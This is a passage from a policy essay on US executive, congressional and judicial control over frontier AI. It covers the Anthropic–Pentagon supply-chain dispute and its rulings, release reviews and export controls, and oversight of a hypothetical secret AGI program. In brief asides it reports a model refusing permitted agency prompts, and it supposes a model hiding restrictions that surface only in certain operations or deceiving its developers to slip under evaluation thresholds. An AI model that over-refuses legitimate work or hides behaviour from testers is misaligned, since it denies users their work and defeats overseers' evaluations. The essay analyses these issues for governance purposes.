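Under a clause like this, Congress and the courts set the limits, and the department's lawyers interpret them from day to day. The government had a serious reason to want this arrangement. A ban with exceptions is less strict than a flat ban, but an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company to approve an exception. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, recalled a meeting on December 4, 2025 at which the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get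 one. But Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the San Francisco order, saw no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

An Anthropic executive had also worried Michael by asking a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects the question to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the dispute reached a crisis that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

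Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its two exclusions. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, a technical judgment that a model's builder is well placed to make. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He may well be right, but that is a reason for Congress to change the law and doesn't by itself justify a supplier setting the limits in the meantime. Anthropic answered that it could decline the work, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

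### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

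Lin pointed out that the first threat would have treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. A government can depend on a product and distrust its maker, so the two threats are not strictly inconsistent. But a government that seriously feared sabotage would hardly want to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying the product.

An early Lawfare analysis noted that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat by the deadline. The lawsuits therefore didn't settle whether the government can use the Act to make a developer hand over a model on the government's terms. Making a developer retrain a model would go further, and that power would matter most to a president who wanted to change Juniper's specification while a private company still owned the model.

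Amodei publicly refused on February 26, though he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. He wrote that the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints decide how the military fights. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military work.

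Agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, the State Department told staff to cancel everything "per POTUS", and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, issued stop-work orders. Nobody seems to have asked whether using Claude in a housing agency or a veterans' hospital was dangerous.

Michael wrote the justification afterward, finishing a four-page memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here." Lin found that the memo was the government's entire rationale. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this memo came from Michael, who had spent three months negotiating with the company.

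Hastings-Woodhouse hoped to avoid this conflict of interest by giving risk estimates to a separate team. Michael may have believed everything he wrote, but he was assessing the danger of a supplier that had just refused him a concession, and he found that the danger had grown as the negotiations went badly.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. Both laws require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The differences between them proved very important.

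| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 provision for the Defense Department | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for federal agencies generally |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
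| Systems at stake | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Notice | To Congress | To the supplier, before the decision unless the need is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit only |
| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside on August 27 | The court upheld the exclusion, 2–1, on September 25 |

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition. Claude runs on government or contractor systems, where Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Anthropic also cannot change, disable or shut down a model once it is installed, and installed models don't change on their own. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining claim was that officials could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because the company had criticized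 them in the press.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. Her best evidence was the government's own behavior, including the ultimatum, Michael's friendly email, and officials' continued discussions about using Mythos, Anthropic's new and unusually capable model, in sensitive cybersecurity work. She blocked the designation, the government-wide ban, and the order to military contractors, but did not object to the department choosing another vendor.

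Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he said she had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces if a supplier it relies on keeps control over lawful uses. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, made a similar point at the D.C. Circuit in May. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026), meaning that a company that has refused two uses might later refuse a third.

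### Training as manipulation

The D.C. Circuit accepted that argument in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from the broader wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product's design to deny its function. He concluded that the person doesn't need a bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but rested his conclusion on its conduct. The company trains Claude to follow a written constitution and builds in restrictions that stop the model from doing some tasks. These restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once.

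Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Katsas replied that the company reshapes Claude's behavior in every new version, and that the department can't keep using old models "trapped in amber". He added that Hegseth could make a clean break without first studying every major contractor's uses of Claude to find a milder remedy.

This is the most important passage in either ruling for a state-led AGI program, because it treats a developer's ordinary alignment work as a possible threat to its customer. The point about new versions is strong, because Lin's finding that an installed model can't change protects the department only while it keeps that model. AI moves too fast for the military to keep one for long, and whoever trains the next version decides what it will refuse.

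The factual case was weaker than the principle. One of the blocked requests was presumably from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government one. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in Anthropic's military terms were purely contractual, and the company had no technical means to enforce them. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone relies on it. Those tests would probably catch a plain refusal. They might miss a restriction hidden so that it appeared only during a certain kind of operation, but a dishonest company could hide one whatever its contract allowed.

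Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" after sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, she read the word as covering only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Anthropic had been "honest and upfront" about its restrictions. She also worried that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat itself.

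Each reading of "manipulate" has some support. Congress wrote "maliciously" before one item on the list but not before "manipulate", which supports Katsas's reading. But nearly every software company designs its products to refuse something. If that is manipulation, the definition covers almost all of them, and the only real limit is the Secretary's judgment that exclusion is necessary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their position.

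Suppose a contractor has trained Juniper to refuse unlawful orders, as the literature on law-following AI recommends. Sooner or later Juniper will refuse an order that the Pentagon's lawyers consider lawful. Under the majority's reasoning, the Secretary could treat the contractor's training as a supply chain risk, even if the contractor had been open about it and acted in good faith. The contractor could protect itself by making Juniper defer to the department's lawyers in every doubtful case, but then the refusal clause would have little effect.

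### Where the courts really disagreed

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and the two results can stand together because a company can be a risk under a definition that covers "any person" without being one under a definition that covers only adversaries. But the judges also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Lin thought the government had punished a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it had dropped a supplier that refused an essential contract term, and would have done so whatever Amodei had written about AI regulation. Lin saw no urgency that could excuse skipping a hearing. The majority accepted that the department had needed to move quickly, and held that any error in skipping notice was harmless because Anthropic got to respond later and lost.

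Officials may have had both motives. They demanded "any lawful use" from every vendor, which suggests that they cared about the clause for its own sake. But Anthropic's refusal of the clause doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Canceling the contract would have been enough, as Anthropic's lawyer told the court.

The timing probably mattered too. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict". Officials running a program to beat China to AGI could claim a similar emergency in almost any week.

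Outside opinion did not decide the outcome. Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic, including ones from retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google, and only Thayer's supported the government. The number of briefs is weak evidence of who was right, since companies and advocacy groups have their own reasons to dislike broad procurement powers.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018. Until the full court takes the case,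 the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems.

### What the Pentagon got

Hegseth and Trump decided this dispute, and Michael supplied the reasons. Congress received letters afterward. Judges reviewed the decision months later and undid part of it. CAISI, the government's main civilian testing center, had no part in the rationale Lin described, and Michael's memo was not based on any test showing that Claude would fail or refuse in a military operation.

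This supports the forecast that officials will use whatever powers they already have, but it also shows the limits of those powers. Anthropic never accepted the clause, and it kept the authority to write Claude's constitution. The government won control over what it bought, which is much less than control over what a developer trains.

The Pentagon could accept that result because it had other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, Anthropic's refusal had changed the military's supplier more clearly than its plans. But the military still needed Claude in the short term. Although officials had called Anthropic a risk, the Department of War gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Trump threatened criminal consequences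 if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

If the leading labs had merged into a full AGI program, the government would have no second supplier. It might then have to negotiate with Juniper's builders or take over the training itself, and the Anthropic case doesn't show which it would choose. The public learned of that case because Anthropic was free to refuse publicly and to sue, but a contractor inside a classified program might not be free to do either.

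### Who decides when a model is dangerous enough to review

The other dispute was over model release, and this time the government wanted more caution rather than fewer restrictions. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It created a category called "covered frontier models" and gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing them.

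The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, sets the threshold. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and other Department of War officials as appropriate. The benchmarks are classified and measure only a model's ability in cyber operations. A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its developers could fall below the threshold.

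Neither CAISI nor its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is on that list. The institute's director is mentioned only once, as the person through whom the Commerce Secretary gives advice on the whole system. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security lead its design. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, so it makes sense to consult it on the subject. But it also conducts cyber operations for the United States, so the official who decides which models are dangerous works for an agency that would like to use them.

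Under the voluntary system, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, and the public release may come later. This sequence is sensible because if a new model can find flaws in the software that hospitals and banks use, the people who defend those systems should get it before criminals do. The same order sets up a clearinghouse to find such flaws and distribute fixes.

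Nothing starts the clock if a company only uses the model internally, so the order leaves the same gap as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

Under one clause, nothing in "this section" of the order authorizes a mandatory license or approval requirement for new models. The clause protects companies less than it appears to, because officials could still use a different law to block a model, and the order's last section gives companies no right to enforce any of the order in court.

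### The June withdrawal

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order and about seven weeks before the voluntary system was due, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Three days earlier, Anthropic had put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The withdrawn models came back on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts these events and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one.

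Export controls are an odd tool for this because Congress designed them to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals. A company can easily sell a missile part in the United States without selling it abroad, but a model that anyone can reach over the internet is much harder to keep inside a border, so a rule barring foreigners from using it can cut off Americans too. The law behind most Commerce Department export controls also exempts them from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court, so a company that objected would have fewer legal arguments than Anthropic had against the Pentagon.

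The government can defend acting this way. In April, Anthropic itself had thought Mythos dangerous enough to limit it to selected organizations, and officials who see a serious threat three days after a launch can't wait for Congress to write a better law. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a president halt work at once, but not restart it alone, whereas in June the executive branch controlled both the halt and the restart.

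For the companies, the worst feature of the June controls was uncertainty. A formal license has published criteria, a deadline for a decision and usually some kind of appeal, but the controls gave developers none of these. The 19-day withdrawal doesn't show who was right, either. Officials may have found a real problem that Anthropic then fixed, or the danger may have been smaller than they feared.

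The government was gentler with OpenAI, asking it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, so formally the company made the decision. But it is hard for a company to refuse a request from a government that can use export controls or bar it from federal work. OpenAI also had a good reason of its own to agree, because a staged release gives a developer time to find problems while few people have the model. Outsiders can't tell from the limited release how much of the caution was OpenAI's.

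The voluntary system did little to clear this up. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). It is reasonable to keep some details secret, because publishing a hacking benchmark would help developers train for the test and show adversaries what worries the NSA. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know who makes the final decision, how long it may take, or what a company can do if it disagrees. Members of Congress have proposed putting testing and the power to block models into law, which would at least require a written procedure.

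In the Pentagon dispute in February, officials pushed a developer to accept fewer limits, but in the release decisions in June they imposed more. This weakens the simple prediction that state control makes AI development more reckless. The executive branch made the final decision both times, using powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

The June case may still make officials look more cautious than they would be in a program of their own. Withdrawing Anthropic's models lost the company money and customers but did fairly little harm to the officials. If the government had built Juniper and promised it to the military, the same officials would be stopping their own project and would have to explain the delay to the president.

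### The testers' place

CAISI should have been central to the release dispute because its job is to test advanced models, but it is small for that job. In 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, Congress allowed it up to $10 million, about a tenth of what the Pentagon was prepared to pay Anthropic each year under the 2025 agreement. That money has to cover computing power for the tests and specialists whom the AI companies also want to hire.

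The center's leadership has been insecure too. The administration removed its own choice of director after four days. That was too soon for a dispute over any particular test, so the removal isn't evidence that officials were punishing an unwelcome result. But the next director knows how quickly the job can end, whereas the director of Naval Reactors can refuse an admiral without expecting to lose the job within days.

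By November, CAISSI's staff were reportedly answering informally to the White House, although on paper they work for the Commerce Department. This could help them, because a tester who can call the White House can reach top officials directly, which the Challenger engineers could not. But because the arrangement is informal, nobody has to record what the testers reported, pass it on unchanged or explain why they ignored it. There may also be no record if White House staff tell the testers which answer would be convenient.

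## Whether Congress, courts and inspectors can bind a secret program

Testers who answer informally to the White House can warn a president but can't restrain one. If Juniper's program were secret, restraint would have to come from Congress, which controls the money, judges, who can rule an order illegal, or inspectors general, who investigate their own agencies. How these bodies handled earlier secret programs is evidence by analogy, but their legal powers are direct evidence, because an AGI program started in December 2026 would operate under the same rules.

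### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

During the Second World War, officials hid the cost of the atomic bomb in several agencies' budgets. Four committee chairmen approved the money on behalf of the rest of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2004 study *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. After Hiroshima, Congress wanted a bigger role. The 1946 law that created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission.

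Two scholars who studied the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1961 called it probably the most powerful congressional committee in the nation's history. Most joint committees can only study a subject, but this one wrote legislation, and nearly every atomic energy bill went to it alone. If the House and Senate passed different versions of a bill, members of the committee negotiated the final one. It averaged about 20 staff, while the law allowed most committees ten.

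The commission also had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. Members insisted on hearing about pending decisions so they could argue with officials before those decisions were final. From 1951, some actions, such as sharing atomic secrets with another country, had to wait 30 days while Congress considered blocking them.

Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

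Even this committee could lose, though it nearly always won when its members were united. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, withheld information on the ground that he was also the president's confidential adviser. In 1973 another chair, Dixy Lee Ray, reorganized the staff without the committee's approval, and the committee didn't stop her because its members disagreed about whether to object.

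Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* provisions, the Energy Secretary must still keep the relevant congressional committees "fully and currently informed", and the rules for the two intelligence committees use the same words. But this requirement is fairly weak on its own. The joint committee could punish an official who ignored it, because the committee controlled the bills the official needed. The committee could also block actions without passing a law, a power the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1983.

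### How the overseers became promoters

The joint committee's members wanted nuclear technology to succeed. They pressed a cautious commission to expand its programs and used legislation to start projects that the White House opposed. Truman made the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, but the committee's chairman had lobbied for it, and one observer overstated the committee's role by crediting it with the decision. When Symington joined, Admiral Rickover's influence over the committee disturbed him. By 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause was calling the committee a "huckster" for the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it the next year.

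Secrecy probably made this worse. Few other members of Congress knew enough to disagree, and the House and Senate usually saw one finished bill instead of competing ones. Members of a similar committee for Juniper would hear alarming intelligence about China that they could not discuss with outsiders. They would also share the blame if the program they had funded fell behind.

From 1954, the law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety, which created a similar conflict of interest. The commission assigned the two jobs to separate staff in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different site in 1963, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. Critics still objected to the dual role, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history.

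On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed the law that broke up the agency, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). It had taken Congress 20 years to separate regulation from development. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over development.

The separation was also incomplete. Congress gave civilian reactors an outside regulator but left the weapons plants with the agency that ran them, and the Energy Department still largely supervises its own safety there. A military AGI program would resemble the weapons plants.

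### Who in Congress would hear about Juniper

The government can protect an especially sensitive project as a special access program, which even people with the right clearance may not see without separate permission. The rules for informing Congress about these programs differ by agency, so a president who could choose which agency housed Juniper would have some control over who heard about it.

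| Where the secret work takes place | Whom officials must tell | When | How officials can limit the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War | The armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days before the program starts | They can restrict sensitive details in reports to the committees' chairs and senior minority members |
| The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency | The same committees | 30 days before the program starts | They can waive the notice and the wait, and tell only the chairs and senior minority members |
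| An agency that no other reporting law covers | The four party leaders in the House and Senate | 30 days before the program starts, with a briefing before any spending | No waiver, but only four people need to know |
| Covert action | The intelligence committees | Normally before it starts | The president can tell only eight members, or explain afterward why there was no advance notice |

The first row comes from the U.S. Code's *Title 10*. According to an editorial note there, the annual reports on these programs ended in December 2021, but notice is still required before a new program begins. The exception for the weapons agency is in *Title 50*. The rule about four leaders is in the U.S. Code's *Congressional Oversight of Sensitive Programs Not Covered by Other Provisions of Law* and expressly covers programs that a president orders.

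Briefing a few congressional leaders is better than briefing nobody, but they could do little with the information. The Congressional Research Service (2019) describes one kind of briefing, limited to intelligence committee leaders, at which nobody takes notes or provides a written record. A senator at such a briefing could learn that Juniper existed but could hardly find a flaw in its safety case, especially without an expert present.

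Covert action means secretly influencing events abroad while hiding the American role. Training Juniper would not qualify, though using it to sabotage a Chinese laboratory might. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, presidents can normally limit notice to the "Gang of Eight" only in extraordinary circumstances. This group consists of the four party leaders in Congress and the top member of each party on each intelligence committee. PolitiFact notes a loophole that lets a president give no advance notice but requires a statement of reasons.

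Officials have also used limited briefings for programs that may not have qualified. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the George W. Bush administration told only a few members of Congress that it was monitoring some Americans' communications without warrants. Other members argued that they were entitled to full briefings because the surveillance was not a covert action, according to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?* In 2009, years after the surveillance and the CIA's detention program began, Dennis Blair, the new director of national intelligence, agreed that neither should have been restricted to limited briefings, Secrecy News reported.

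Recent practice has been uneven. Secretary of State Marco Rubio alerted the Gang of Eight before the 2026 strikes on Iran but not before the January raid on Venezuela, which he thought a leak could endanger, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack*. In October 2025 officials explained the legal basis for strikes on alleged drug boats to some Republican senators but not to Mark Warner, a Democrat in the Gang of Eight (Roll Call's *Warner demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing* (2025)). Military operations have their own notice rules, but these cases suggest that an administration may treat briefings as a favor to its allies.

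### Control of money

A simple majority in either chamber of Congress can refuse to fund Juniper, and the president cannot veto that refusal. If Congress instead passed a bill restricting Juniper and the president vetoed it, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Withholding money works as a check only if members know what they are funding, and most of those who voted for the Manhattan Project's funding did not know what it was for.

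Officials can also look for money elsewhere. In the 1980s, after Congress had cut off military aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, members of President Reagan's staff supported them with foreign donations and the profits from secret arms sales to Iran. They kept this up for about two years before the press and Congress found out.

AI companies already pay for their own chips and researchers, so if the president gained the final say over a company through contracts and export controls, an AGI program could be state-led with very little federal money. Congress would then need to restrict what officials may do with the model, as well as what they may spend.

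If a program does depend on federal money, Congress could fund it one stage at a time. It might pay for Juniper's training but withhold money for internal deployment until it had seen the results and voted again. This would give Congress, by constitutional means, some of the blocking power the joint committee once had. Congress could debate in closed session, but several hundred members would have to know something about the program, and the president would object to the delay and the risk of a leak.

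### The president's power to remove regulators

For most of the past century, Congress let the president dismiss certain regulators only for cause, usually meaning "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The president couldn't dismiss them just for disagreeing with him. The Supreme Court upheld this restriction in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

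In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He didn't claim cause. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that the FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, judges violations and sues companies. He reasoned that a president who is responsible for this work must be able to fire the people doing it, because otherwise voters can't tell whom to blame. This resembles the argument that the president should be in charge of AGI because the office is elected. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that no clause of the Constitution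 mentions removal, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887.

The decision directly concerned only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Trump had already dismissed dozens of officials who could legally be removed only for cause. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that they included Democratic members of agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

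Two of the dismissals are especially relevant to AGI. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines secret surveillance programs, leaving it without a quorum. That June he dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a legal cause, three weeks after ordering the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Nobody has shown that Trump fired Hanson over his safety judgments. But the commission was the best American precedent for a safety board with binding power, and its remaining members now know that a president can fire them for refusing a license.

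An AGI board would be in an even weaker position, because its veto would apply to a program inside the executive branch, and possibly to the military, where courts are most protective of presidents. In 1945, Truman's staff worried about how severely the administration's own atomic energy bill limited the president's power to remove the people in charge, and the administration quietly dropped the bill partly for that reason.

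The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is the main exception. The Court suggested that it may be special because it follows a tradition that began with the first national banks, a history that an AGI board could not claim. According to Ballotpedia, the justices voted 5–4 the same day in *Trump v. Cook* to keep Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in office while her lawsuit continues, but left open whether Trump has cause to remove her.

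### What kind of board could still say no

If Congress wrote removal protection into the law creating Juniper's board, a court would probably strike it out and leave the rest of the law in force, as the Supreme Court has done before. The board would keep its veto, but the president could fire any member who used it. Congress could guard against this by writing the law so that the program's authority to train models ends if the removal protection ends.

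Congress could also make firing members less useful. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may still be able to require a quorum, a supermajority and the Senate's consent to new members. Suppose Juniper needs four votes from a board of five, and the president fires two members who refuse to approve the model. If the law requires four-fifths of the members then in office, the remaining three can approve it. If the law requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the program has to wait until the Senate confirms a replacement who votes yes. The law would also have to prevent the president from filling the seats temporarily without the Senate's consent.

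This protection depends on the Senate, where a majority from the president's party might confirm anyone. The president's lawyers might also argue that Congress can't make the commander in chief wait for a board. Congress would have a good answer if it was funding the program, since it could have refused to fund it at all. But no court has decided the question for AI.

A body that only helps Congress could have real independence. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and GAO, the congressional watchdog, already works this way. Congress could set up a similar office to examine Juniper, and the president could not fire its head. But officials might refuse to let its staff into the laboratory, and the office could not order the program to stop, so its findings would matter most if Congress voted on money for each stage.

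The ruling leaves it unclear whether Congress can protect less senior officials from removal. If the Energy Secretary appointed the head of Juniper's independent technical authority, older cases suggest that Congress could limit that person's removal. But the ABA Journal reported that Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, finds the opinion's language broad enough that it might apply to ordinary federal employees. In that case, the engineer on the night shift could have no more protection from removal than the board.

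### Inspectors general

Congress created most of the modern inspectors general in 1978 to look for waste, fraud and abuse inside federal agencies. They can see agency records, demand documents from contractors and report to both Congress and the head of the agency, but they cannot order anyone to stop an activity.

Even so, an inspector general can find out a lot about a secret program. In 2004 John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, reported that some interrogators had used methods beyond those the Justice Department had approved. George Tenet, the agency's director, suspended the harshest methods for a legal review, but the CIA resumed some of them within months. In 2007 a later director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office. The public didn't see most of the 2004 report until 2009.

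The Secretary of War can block an inquiry by the department's inspector general if it requires access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence or certain other secrets and blocking it is necessary for national security. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to explain why. An inquiry into Juniper's military use would almost certainly qualify. The same law gives the Energy Secretary no such power, which is one reason to put the program in the Energy Department.

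On January 24, 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department. The law lets a president remove them for any reason but requires 30 days' notice to Congress and, since 2022, a detailed explanation for each removal. The White House sent short emails that cited changing priorities, and the dismissals took effect immediately.

Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because he could give the proper notice and fire them again a month later. The notice requirement can therefore slow a president down and create a public record, but it can't keep an inspector general in place. The special inspector general that Hastings-Woodhouse suggests for an AGI project would have the same weakness unless Congress made the program's funding depend on having one.

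### Who could sue

Courts can stop a president quickly if someone with standing sues. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Their owners sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to seize them. He returned the mills that day. An AI company that objected to a takeover would have a similar case, though modern laws might give the president a stronger legal basis than Truman had.

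A program that was already running in secret would be much harder to challenge. A person who sues must usually show a concrete injury of their own, and fear of a dangerous model that threatens everyone probably isn't enough. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it couldn't prove that the government was likely to monitor them. Individual members of Congress usually can't sue over a loss of legislative power either.

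In one case much like Juniper's, residents of Hawaii wanted the Navy to study the environmental risks of storing nuclear weapons at a site on Oahu. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there. Environmental law still applied to the Navy, but in 1981 the Supreme Court held that, because of this secrecy, whether the Navy had followed it was "beyond judicial scrutiny", so judges could not enforce it.

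Someone with a clear injury may still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence that would endanger national security. In the leading case, three widows sued after a bomber crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in 1953 without reading the report. About half a century later, a victim's daughter obtained a copy, which described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. If Juniper injured someone, the safety case that could prove negligence would be the kind of document the government would withhold.

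Contractors have the same problem. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered a dispute over a canceled stealth aircraft. Courts could not resolve it without exposing secrets, so the Court left each side with the money it already had. A contractor that stopped work on Juniper for safety reasons might find that no court could decide whether it had broken its contract. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon partly because its dispute was public, and even then judges took months and disagreed.

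Congress could create a special court for these cases. Since 1978, judges whom the president cannot fire have met in secret to approve surveillance of suspected foreign agents. Such judges could not evaluate Juniper's safety case themselves, but they could check that the board had voted and that nobody had withheld a dissent. A president could still bypass the new court, as President Bush bypassed the surveillance court for years with his warrantless program.

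### Three bills about private developers

As of December 2026, Congress has three main proposals for controlling advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes all three as rules for AI companies. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three, since it sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves testing to independent organizations. The first version, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, scaled a company's duties to its size and aimed to replace differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision would not override stronger state laws. It probably would not constrain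 Juniper if a federal agency were the developer. If a contractor built the model, the contractor might have to accept an audit, but the agency could cite secrecy and tell it to stop cooperating.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a license before releasing an advanced model. This requirement would be a strong check on commercial products but a weak one on Juniper, whose most dangerous use might be inside the laboratory. Even if the law covered transfers to other agencies, the Commerce Department would be licensing a model ordered by the president it answers to.

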